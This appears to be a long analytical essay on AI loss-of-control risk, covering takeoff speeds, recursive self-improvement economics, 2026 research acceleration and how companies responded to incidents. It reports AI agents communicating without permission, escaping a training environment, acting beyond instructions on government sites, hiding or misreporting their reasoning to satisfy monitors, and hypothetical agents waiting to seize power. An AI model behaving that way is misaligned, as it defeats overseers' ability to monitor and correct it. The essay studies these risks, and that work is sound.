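According to Davidson, the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment turn into one of two more familiar problems: either the AI is misaligned, or a small group of people ends up with the power. He finds it hard to see how the leaders of the United States, China and the main AI companies could lose control if they had truthful AI to warn them. He guesses that an outcome in which researchers solve the technical alignment problem but everyone is still disempowered is about ten times less likely than either a catastrophe from misalignment or an extreme concentration of power.

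Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the nonprofit Forethought, described the second possibility to 80,000 Hours. In her scenario, elections continue and the candidate who offers the best material benefits wins, while a handful of people decide foreign policy, direct investment and shape what everyone else believes. For an ordinary citizen, this might feel much like gradual disempowerment. But it isn't loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it, because those few people still control the AI.

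Kulveit thinks control could be lost this way, because he expects institutions to align their AI with the institution rather than with its leader. If the US government's AI served the government as a whole, officials could end up approving decisions they had no real power to change. If it served the president personally, the country would become a dictatorship, which he expects both the state and its citizens to resist. Davidson asked why officials wouldn't foresee this and change the AI's goals. A co-author suggested that some would foresee it and accept it, taking wealth and power for the next hundred years in exchange for letting their AI act without their control afterwards.

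That might describe a few people, but it is weak evidence for what all of them would do. Davidson's objection is therefore strong against the claim that everyone would lose control, but weaker against a middle case he finds coherent, in which AI systems don't seek power but don't fully represent people's interests either. He doubts this would last, because people could set millions of AI researchers to work on improving alignment. But they would have to want better alignment, and a company that profits from flattering its customers may not.

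### When every agent is loyal

If Kulveit and colleagues are right, making each agent loyal to its owner would not be enough to prevent a loss of control, because the owners compete. Consider two rival countries with honest AI advisers. Each must decide whether to keep requiring human approval for major decisions, which is safer but slower. The points represent how well each country does.

| | B keeps the rules | B drops the rules |
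|---|---|---|
| A keeps the rules | A 10, B 10 | A 5, B 12 |
| A drops the rules | A 12, B 5 | A 7, B 7 |

A and B each gain two points by dropping the rules, whatever the other does. Two perfectly loyal advisers would therefore recommend it, and both countries would end up with seven points instead of ten. Better alignment would only make the advisers give this advice more reliably.

Loyal advisers could also recommend a treaty. If the countries face this choice every year, and each would respond to a breach by permanently dropping its own rules, a government that breaks the treaty gains two points once and loses three in every later year. It does at least as well by keeping the treaty if it values next year's points at least 40% as much as this year's. Davidson thinks such agreements would be fairly easy, because only a few countries and companies lead in AI and their systems could help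 them negotiate.

But he also lists reasons they might fail. Each country's AI might have to inspect the other's training data and code to check that the other side was keeping its word, and neither government may be willing to expose its secrets. A researcher who helped develop the theory adds that there is often no obviously right way to divide the gains from cooperating. And if dropping the rules first gave one country a decisive lead, it would have no reason to fear what its rival did the following year.

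## Would automated AI research make the last steps fast?

According to step 7 of the argument, AI will take over most of the research that produces its successors, and AI development will then speed up. The first claim began to come true inside Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026, though people still direct the work. There is some evidence for the second too, but researchers disagree about whether the speed-up will reinforce itself or level off. That depends mainly on how quickly new ideas get harder to find and how far automated researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. Current estimates of both are so uncertain that they are consistent with anything from explosive progress to a modest, temporary boost.

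### Slow and fast takeoff

In *Superintelligence*, which AI Impacts summarises, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if months or years, and fast if minutes to days. Most of today's debate is about moderate takeoffs, so it needs a finer distinction.

In 2018, Christiano proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. At its recent growth of about 3% a year, world output takes 23 years to double. Doubling in four years would require 19% growth a year, so even a slow takeoff would be very fast by historical standards.

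*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) argues that a slow takeoff is more likely, because before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that would already transform the world. History mostly fits this expectation, since world output has rarely doubled in some period without first doubling over a period four times as long. AI Impacts finds an exception between 4000 and 3000 BC, and most likely another between 10,000 and 4000 BC, but none since.

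The LessWrong post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* points out that steady progress in AI could fail Christiano's test. Suppose AI produces 1% of world output and that part quadruples every year, while the rest grows by 3% a year. Total output goes from 100 to 106, 121 and 172 in the first three years, then to 367 in the fourth. Output more than doubles in that last year without having doubled over the four years before it, even though the AI part grew at the same rate throughout. People could also lose control of AI systems before those systems had much effect on output.

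Gradual progress can still be fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though each point is barely higher than the one next to it. In Tom Davidson's model, which the post discusses, AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by value, to being able to do all of them. It becomes far better than people within another year.

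### How AI research could feed on itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply a standard economic model of research to AI. Let *A* be the quality of AI software, measured by how little computing it takes to train a model to a given level. The computing needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so by this measure *A* rose 700-fold. Let *R* be the amount of research input. Then

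growth rate of *A* = *R*^*λ* × *A*^(−*β*)

Here *λ* describes how much extra research helps. If it is 0.6, doubling *R* makes progress 52% faster rather than 100%, perhaps because some researchers duplicate others' work. *β* describes how much harder new ideas become to find. If it is 0.5, each doubling of *A* makes progress 29% slower for the same amount of research.

While people do the research, *R* grows only as fast as companies can hire and buy computers. If AI does all the research, *R* rises with *A*, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same machines. The growth rate then becomes *A*^(*λ* − *β*), so progress speeds up if *λ*/*β* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. With the numbers above, each doubling of *A* makes progress 1.52 × 0.71 = 1.07 times as fast.

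The table assumes that *β* is 0.5 and that the first doubling takes three months.

| *λ* | *λ*/*β* | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 7% longer | 42 months |
| 0.5 | 1 | the same | 30 months |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 7% shorter | 22 months |
| 1 | 2 | 29% shorter | 10 months |

Progress can therefore slow down even when AI does all the research. But if *λ*/*β* is 2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in little more than ten months. Real software would hit some limit first, so the size of an explosion also depends on how far today's software is from that limit.

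### Estimates of the feedback

Researchers can estimate *λ*/*β* from past progress without knowing *λ* or *β* separately. When software improves at a steady rate, the growth in research input must exactly offset the growing difficulty. The ratio then equals the growth rate of *A* divided by the growth rate of *R*.

Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate from Epoch AI researchers that software efficiency triples every year. They assume that research input also tripled every year, so *λ*/*β* equals 1, which is the boundary. A newer Epoch AI estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year would raise the ratio to 2.1. Another group estimates that the initial training of the largest models improves 2.5-fold a year, which would lower the ratio to 0.83.

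Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, concluded that the feedback could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulated progress after AI had fully automated AI research, with *λ*/*β* starting anywhere from 0.4 to 3.6. They estimated about a 60% chance that more than three years of progress at the recent pace would happen in less than a year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would.

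The simulation, published by the nonprofit Forethought, holds computing power constant and assumes that half of recent AI progress came from using more of it. Software would therefore have to improve twice as fast as before to keep AI progressing at the same pace.

The discussion so far assumes that AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues also ask whether today's partial automation is enough for a *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which progress keeps speeding up without more staff or computing. On Epoch's index of AI capabilities, each doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. If *λ*/*β* is 1, the acceleration sustains itself only if a 4.5-point gain also doubles the effective research input, an increase of about 15% per point.

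They put the actual figure at no more than about 9% per point. Anthropic staff surveyed for the release of Claude Mythos Preview said AI made them about four times as productive, whereas studies had not clearly shown any gain when Claude Code came out in February 2025. Anthropic's models gained about 16 points over roughly this period, and a fourfold gain over 16 points compounds at about 9% per point.

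This result is sensitive to its assumptions. If software efficiency improves tenfold a year, the threshold drops to about 7%, and a gain of 9% per point would be enough. But the fourfold gain in productivity is probably much too high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes it to mean that AI helps as much as if every technical employee worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking, and calls this very unlikely. A twofold gain over 16 points would be only 4% per point, which is below both thresholds. However, this average could understate the recent gain per point. If productivity had doubled over just the latest four points, the gain would be 19% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect of each point to be growing.

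### The computing bottleneck

AI researchers have to test their ideas, which takes a lot of computing power. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing for experiments and 10% for the final training of its models. A million automated researchers might come up with more ideas than there is computing power to test.

A constant-elasticity formula shows how much this could matter. It combines computing *K* and research labour *L* with equal weights:

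*R* = (½*K*^*ρ* + ½*L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

The exponent *ρ* describes how well one input can replace the other. When *ρ* is 1, they are perfect substitutes. The further *ρ* falls below zero, the more a shortage of either input holds research back. Suppose *K* and *L* both start at 1, and AI then increases *L* while *K* stays fixed. If *ρ* is negative, *L*^*ρ* shrinks towards zero, and *R* cannot exceed 2^(−1/*ρ*).

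| Research labour | Research input if *ρ* = −1 | Research input if *ρ* = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |
| 100 times | 1.98 times | 6 times |
| 1,000 times | almost 2 times | 10 times |
| Unlimited | 2 times | 32 times |

If progress rose in proportion to research input, the first ceiling would allow two years of progress in one year, and the second would allow 32. But even with *ρ* at −0.2, a thousand times as much labour raises research input only a third of the way to its ceiling. As research input nears the ceiling, better software adds less and less to it while ideas keep getting harder to find, so the feedback eventually stops.

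In practice, computing isn't fixed. The world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, and the ceiling rises in proportion to the computing available for research. That makes it easier for fast progress to continue, but the pace depends partly on chip factories and power stations.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) is the best-known attempt to estimate how well labour can replace computing, and its two models gave opposite answers. In one, labour and computing replace each other well, which corresponds to a positive *ρ* and no ceiling. The other assumes that experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Under that assumption, labour and computing can hardly replace each other, so extra researchers with no extra computing would achieve almost nothing.

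It is hard to tell from AI companies' records which model is right. The companies have been increasing their staff two- to threefold a year and their computing at a similar rate, which gives little evidence of what would happen if labour grew a thousandfold while computing stood still. Few of them publish what they spend on wages and experiments, so researchers have to estimate it. Past behaviour may also be a poor guide, because a company with plenty of AI researchers and too few chips would have good reason to design smaller experiments. Eth and Davidson think such workarounds could keep the feedback going.

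Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing, though this would be expensive. A cheaper method is to ask managers how much more they would get done with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

Tasks that only people can do could be a bottleneck too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes AI that becomes cheaper to run from AI that can do more kinds of research task. By Amdahl's law, if people still had to do work that takes up a tenth of research time, unlimited AI labour could make research at most ten times as fast. Cheaper AI would not raise that limit, but AI that could do some of the work left to people would.

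### How much faster AI research became in 2026

The best evidence comes from METR, which spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

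The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, on which its models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Alternative analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. The lower figure could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

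According to Lorica (2026), *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but only tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 0.8 of that increase, Anthropic's pace would have been 1.2 without AI, so AI would be making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. If the pace rose only to 1.4, the lower estimate, the same calculation gives about 1.3.

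Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), so even 1.3 would be at the top of his range. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. This would count strongly against the computing objection, but outsiders can't examine the reasoning. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

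Anthropic had been more cautious in public than in private about how much AI was speeding up its research. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the company said publicly in August that the speed-up was less than twofold. In an unpublished version of its report, it gave a central estimate just below two and acknowledged that the true figure could be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In a separate review of Anthropic's August risk report (2026), METR agreed that the company's mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

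Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of its research AI does. Patel's *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) reports that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means doing most of a task from general instructions while people only supervise. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), adds that Claude did none of the measured work fully on its own. The index covers about 15,000 tasks sampled from July's records. Claude investigated how each kind of task was carried out and a separate Claude model did the grading, so the 26% depends partly on Claude's assessment of its own work.

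People see very little of this work directly. Each week, Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity for further checks and pass roughly the 50 most urgent to a person.

Some narrower gains are much larger than a doubling. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic tests each new model by asking it to make some training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Gains like this can produce only a short spurt if they affect one part of the work. If that part accounts for half of the cost of training and the other half stays the same, a 52-fold improvement makes training as a whole 1.96 times as efficient, and further improvements to that part can never make it twice as efficient.

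OpenAI's figures mostly measure how much its researchers use agents. According to Patel, the heaviest 10% of users went from about $1,000 of agent use a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that by mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 workdays for each human workday. An agent's workday is probably worth much less than a person's, since agents still fail at more than half of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour research tasks. OpenAI does not expect overall progress to keep up with these numbers.

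OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. It hopes the system could also work on alignment, but says OpenAI should not necessarily pursue rapid recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a coordinated slowdown. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic would slow down or pause only if its closest rivals verifiably did the same.

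### What forecasters expect

The forecasts below are hard to compare, because they concern different events.

| Forecaster | Date | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Experts surveyed by METR | August 2025 | 20% chance that growth in effective computing triples by 2029 |
| Superforecasters surveyed by METR | August 2025 | 8% chance of the same |
| Jack Clark, Anthropic | May 2026 | 60% chance by the end of 2028 of AI that could build its own successor unaided |
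| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster | November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | November 2026 | More than 50% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil, Google DeepMind | November 2026 | About 20% chance of the same; median of 2040 for full automation |

Superforecasters are people with unusually good records in forecasting contests. Effective computing combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of the software. Epoch's index has tended to rise in step with the logarithm of computing. If METR's estimate of a doubled pace is right, Anthropic is therefore already a good part of the way to the threefold acceleration these forecasters thought unlikely.

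When Patel brought Erdil and Kokotajlo together on a podcast, Erdil said that an explosion would require many tenfold improvements in how efficiently AI uses a fixed amount of computing and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. He gave this a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years because he did not think the evidence justified more. Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027, and he expected weaknesses such as AI's need for huge amounts of data to disappear quickly after that. They agreed that their probabilities were not very far apart, and that even Erdil's lower probability would call for serious preparation.

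Erdil has also shortened his timeline. In April 2025, he and Tamay Besiroglu told Patel that artificial general intelligence was three decades away. His 2040 median for full automation is about 15 years earlier than that, though the two milestones may differ somewhat.

Patel changed his mind mainly because of mathematics, where AI went from struggling with school competitions in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours in 2026. AI has not shown much ability to ask deep new questions, but Patel thinks this matters less for AI research than for mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, while an AI company can use a change that makes training cheaper even if nobody can explain why it works. Patel expects AI to find many such changes through persistent trial and by combining ideas from different fields.

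This is a good argument about research labour, but it leaves out the time and money that experiments take. A computer can check a finished proof cheaply. Testing whether a new training method works in the largest models may require training a very large model, which can take weeks and a great deal of money. If small experiments predict the results of large ones well, AI research will resemble mathematics and Patel's forecast looks reasonable. If they don't, AI research could look more like drug development, where a good idea still has to go through a long trial.

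In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Ramez Naam (2026), who thinks forecasters read too much into METR's graph, also doubts that an explosion is coming soon. But Christiano now thinks very rapid progress is likely very soon unless companies pause, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Quickly, There's No Time*. That timetable would be hard to reconcile with the slow takeoff he considered more likely in 2018. For world output to double during 2029 and still meet his test for a slow takeoff, it would have to grow by about 37% in both 2027 and 2028.

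### Does the argument need a fast takeoff?

The wider argument depends more on AI taking over the research than on the research speeding up. Suppose each new generation of models has a 5% chance of acquiring a fault that people miss and all later generations inherit. After 20 generations, the chance that at least one such fault is present is 64%, whether those generations took two years or twenty.

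A faster pace mainly leaves less time to find the fault. METR's investigation took eleven weeks. At twice the old pace, Anthropic's models would have made 22 weeks' worth of progress in that time. At ten times the old pace, they would have made more than two years' worth, and METR's conclusions would describe models the company had long since replaced. Whether slow change would be safer is a separate question.

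Some versions of the argument hardly depend on takeoff. Gradual disempowerment could happen with AI only somewhat better than today's, if enough institutions adopted it and stopped needing people. In *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the economics writer Noah Smith doubts that the AI safety debate should center on intelligence explosions.

A fast takeoff would make parts of the gradual scenario less likely. Governments, armies and hospitals take years to become dependent on new technology, and they would have little time if AI far surpassed human ability within a year. Steckler's point about slow-moving armed forces is therefore stronger against a takeover in 2027 than against one in 2045. An AI that had to seize power before people had handed much of it over would need greater abilities, or would have to rely on the AI companies, which already let agents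 do much of their work.

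## If change is gradual, would people notice and correct it in time?

People noticed the July attack on Hugging Face. Within a month OpenAI had paused some training, tightened its test environments and extended its monitoring. This response counts against step 8, in which attempts at correction fail. But the agents had been communicating without permission for 68 days before an alert exposed them, and most of the corrections were voluntary. People also disagree about whether we can learn anything from fixing today's agents about agents that could take over.

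### Why gradual progress might be safer

If AI improves in small steps, the first misaligned agents should be too weak to do lasting damage. Their failures would alarm people, and researchers would study what went wrong so that developers could train the next models differently. Those models would then help check their successors, so oversight would improve along with the agents. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) attributes a similar view to Christiano, describing him as a longstanding believer that AI would take off fairly gradually and that people would make it safe.

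Chatbots are one example of people noticing a problem and correcting it. The evaluation group Transluce tested several generations of chatbots on 690,853 simulated users in distress. GPT-4o encouraged users' delusions in 82% of chats, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in about 6%, according to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*. Some earlier models explicitly endorsed suicide in 2% or 3% of cases, but the leading developers' current models never did. Platformer partly credits lawsuits for the improvement.

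Conditions for noticing and correcting the harm were unusually good, though. Families could see it and sue over it, developers could measure it with simulated users, and the chatbots had nothing to gain by hiding it. At least one of these conditions is missing when an agent cheats on a test, because the agent can gain by hiding the cheating.

The other part of the hopeful case is that AI can check AI. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. Whether small steps make this safer depends on how the chance of missing a fault changes with step size. Suppose a checker has a 30% chance of missing a serious fault in one big jump, and developers split the jump into ten equal steps.

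| If the chance of a miss... | Chance per step | Chance of at least one miss in ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| falls with the square of the step's size | 0.3% | 3% |
| falls in proportion to the step's size | 3% | 26% |
| is the same for every step, however small | 5% | 40% |

Small steps help a great deal in the first case, hardly help in the second, and make things worse in the third, because each handover is another chance for the checker to have the same fault it is looking for. GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the agents' point of view when it read the records of the July attack, which is some evidence of shared blind spots. Nobody has measured which case is closest to reality.

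### The first system that could take over

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think the hopeful case fails once AI is able to overpower humanity. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that all the experiments take place before that point, but the solution has to work after it, on the first attempt. They compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't go and repair once it has left.

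Even if AI capabilities increase gradually, a new model that is only slightly more capable than the last one might be the first that could misbehave without being stopped. Its good behavior under supervision is some evidence of what it will do then, but not much, just as a cashier's honesty in front of her manager is limited evidence of what she will do on the first night she is alone with the keys to the safe.

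Gradual progress does help in one way. As in July, agents that can achieve little by permitted means have reason to take risks early, when a bid for power will probably fail. Slow progress allows more time for such failures before any attempt could succeed.

How people respond to these failures matters just as much. Suppose 1,000 agents would try to seize power if the odds were good enough. 900 would try with a 20% chance of success, and 100 would wait for a 90% chance. Developers see the early attempts and train against them, which corrects 90% of the impatient agents and none of the patient ones. Visible attempts fall by 90%, which looks like success, but all 100 patient agents remain and now make up more than half of the 190 agents that would still seize power.

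Yudkowsky and Soares are therefore right that a falling number of incidents is weak evidence of safety, but this doesn't show that the fixes fail. If impatient and patient agents want power for the same reason, training that removes that reason could fix both. Many agents are also copies of one model, so they may vary less than the agents in this example. The argument is stronger against fixes that catch bad behaviour than against fixes that change what a model is trying to do, though developers would have to find such fixes and confirm that they work.

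### Time to learn and time to become dependent

A slow takeoff helps most with work that can't be sped up much. Investigations like METR's at Anthropic take weeks, legislatures need months or years to pass a law, and independent groups need time to repeat an experiment before anyone should rely on its result.

Gradual change helps much less if people spend the extra years handing over more work. Suppose a serious failure would cost a company €50 million, and giving up its agents would cost €100,000. The company should give them up if the chance of such a failure is above 0.2%. After three more years of relying on them, giving them up might cost €10 million, because the people who used to do the work have left. The company should now keep the agents unless the chance of failure is above 20%. A warning that would have persuaded it to give up the agents at the start may no longer do so, even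 though the company is weighing its costs sensibly.

If adoption takes decades, as Narayanan expects, people would therefore have more time to learn from mistakes, but institutions could also lose the ability to correct them in that time. A hospital can avoid some of this by keeping enough staff who can work without agents, as it keeps a generator for power cuts. That costs money every year and will look wasteful as long as nothing goes wrong.

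### A warning shot and two repairs

OpenAI called the July attack a "warning shot" for itself and the world. Its first repair, a few days before the attack, shows how people can respond to a warning without understanding it. In early July the agents' activity caused an internal service to fail. The security team closed one known weakness, removed exposed login details and rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the agents' message board. OpenAI then resumed its cybersecurity tests. By 8 July, the day OpenAI says the rebuild ended, agents had set up a new board and regained access to the internet.

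The team had fixed the failure it could see. The first unauthorised message was sent on 12 May, but the alert that led OpenAI to discover the full incident came only on 19 July.

The second repair went much further. OpenAI stopped its strongest models from running code in its research systems, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. It strengthened isolation and extended its monitoring to all training and evaluation in which models at or above GPT-5.6 Sol's level use tools. When the monitor reports a probable breach of a critical boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. It also began training models against cheating and dishonesty at more stages.

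OpenAI estimates that monitoring an agent's work adds about 20% to the computing it requires, so the same machines can run about a sixth fewer agents if all of them are monitored.

They didn't prevent further trouble. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training again in late September, hours after disclosing that its agents had acted beyond their instructions on US government websites. In one case, agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. The commission said the agents had accessed no nonpublic information, and the Department of Education found no sign of effects on its website or databases.

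TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) links the pause to a separate incident on 20 September, when a research model escaped a restricted training environment, and reports that the kill switch also failed. The incident happened about a month after OpenAI had described its stronger isolation.

By November, OpenAI was training models without an internet connection and could stop research models' output within 35 seconds of being told to, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026). It had also concluded that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models, and was monitoring all internal use that involved tools (EconoTimes, *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, 2026).

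Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) quotes Chris Krebs, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, who said after the July attack that every organisation should know whether it can spot an AI operating in its network and shut it down fast. OpenAI is now better prepared to shut an AI down than to spot one. Its August procedure aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the monitor picking something up, and allowed another 30 minutes for people to judge it. Stopping the model then takes 35 seconds, which is about 1% of the total if both earlier stages take the full time. Stopping it faster doesn't help with activity that the monitor never picks up.

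### Disagreement about the cause

People can agree that something went badly wrong and still disagree about what to fix. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes the agents' actions as an unintended byproduct of trying to solve the evaluation. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) that the company is wrong to treat the problem as mostly prosaic. Brockman, in *The Defender's Window*, says OpenAI had underestimated what its models could do against real computer systems.

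If the main cause was weak security, a company can fix it and carry on, but if it was the goals the models learned in training, better isolation only delays the problem. OpenAI is working on both, so the dispute over the cause hasn't prevented correction. It does affect how much evidence people should demand before training resumes. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote that no lab had a robust solution.

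Outsiders also find it hard to tell how much a repair has achieved. Commenters quoted by the Chinese business outlet Yicai asked what evidence would let anyone outside OpenAI confirm that its systems were now secure. Some suspected that a safety pause could become an excuse for a training run that had gone badly (刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*). OpenAI has since begun letting four outside groups, including METR and Apollo Research, assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. OpenAI set up this pilot itself, but it answers the commenters much better than another assurance from the company would.

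### Requests, promises and rules

In late July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement in which they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. The signatories, who later numbered nearly 1,400, include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

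The staff asked for the means to slow AI down if that became necessary, because each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. News coverage made the request sound stronger. ABC11's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported that they had urged the government to slow AI down. Some of the staff went further in their personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people must coordinate to slow the race in order to survive, and John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted AI companies to start designing ways to coordinate without waiting for the government.

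By September the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had both called for a slowdown. Christiano had been one of the best-known people to expect enough time for correction. But when he announced that he was joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, he said he saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

President Trump agreed with Xi Jinping to share information about AI dangers, but told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Some investors dismissed talk of a slowdown as an attempt by the leading companies to get rules that would protect them from competitors. Suspicion of the companies' motives is reasonable, but it doesn't explain away what the agents did in July.

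Several of these responses sound like commitments, so it helps to ask who could enforce each one.

| Response | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pauses | OpenAI |
| Its Preparedness Framework, which sets safeguards for dangerous capabilities | OpenAI, which is rewriting it |
| Its safety committee's power to halt a release | The committee, under an agreement with California's attorney general |
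| *Pacing the Frontier* | Nobody, because it is a request |
| The US–China agreement to share information | Only the two governments |
| The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September | Nobody unless Congress passes it |

The committee's power to halt releases comes closest to an outside constraint, and Christiano is joining the committee. But halting a release doesn't stop a company from using the model internally, and the July attack involved a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

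OpenAI's own rules have had some effect. In August the company could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability defined in its framework. As the framework required, OpenAI slowed work on the model until it had the right safeguards (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). On 1 September it confirmed that Astra had reached this level. This is good evidence that a threshold set in advance can lead to action before an accident. The weakness is that the same company writes the threshold, decides whether a model has reached it, and can change it afterwards.

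OpenAI has also argued for stricter rules. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, says that structured safety documentation "should be required" before anyone continues a major reinforcement learning run. A safety case, a tool also used in aviation and nuclear power, is a detailed argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration. On pacing, its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* supports government incentives and joint action by companies, but says only that concrete proposals will come "soon".

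### What had slowed by December

OpenAI's August pause covered two weeks of reinforcement learning on models intended for release. If agents' task horizons double every 105 days and the pause delayed every later model by two weeks, horizons on any given date would be about 9% shorter than without the pause. The company also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and kept many Astra workloads paused until they met its new security standard. The September pause was in addition to these measures. Anthropic told Axios that it had delayed the initial training of a recent model to improve security.

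New models still came out. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in August that the company still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect only later ones. Astra and Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 were both available by November. METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before covers the period up to October, so a delay of a few weeks would hardly show in it. So there is evidence that particular projects slowed, but none yet that AI progress as a whole did.

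Competition makes a longer delay difficult. When OpenAI announced its pause, some of its investors were already disappointed that it was growing more slowly than Anthropic. OpenAI's revenue had risen by 18% in a quarter to $6.7 billion, while Anthropic's was more than $11.5 billion.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported on 24 November that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates described models that were difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. Some models hid their reasoning or gave a false account of it to satisfy monitors. Some staff thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted to stop training new models. The sources are anonymous, so outsiders can't check their descriptions, but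 neither company denied in its published reply that the problem exists. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage.

One proposal was to stop releasing the strongest models and use them only inside the companies. That would keep them away from criminals and careless customers, but it would do much less about steps 6 and 7, in which agents gain a foothold inside an AI company and take over its research. Anthropic's spokesperson similarly said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. Withholding the strongest models could also make gradual progress look sudden from outside. The public would see only the failures of weaker models, while the more serious warnings would reach company employees, who may be unable to discuss them.

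### Which warning signs could trigger action?

In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, proposes seven warning signs based on how intelligence agencies track threats. The last column of the table is an assessment of how early each sign could justify action.

| Indicator | What it means | Use as an early trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Secretly pursuing other goals while seeming aligned | Poor: success means that nobody sees it |
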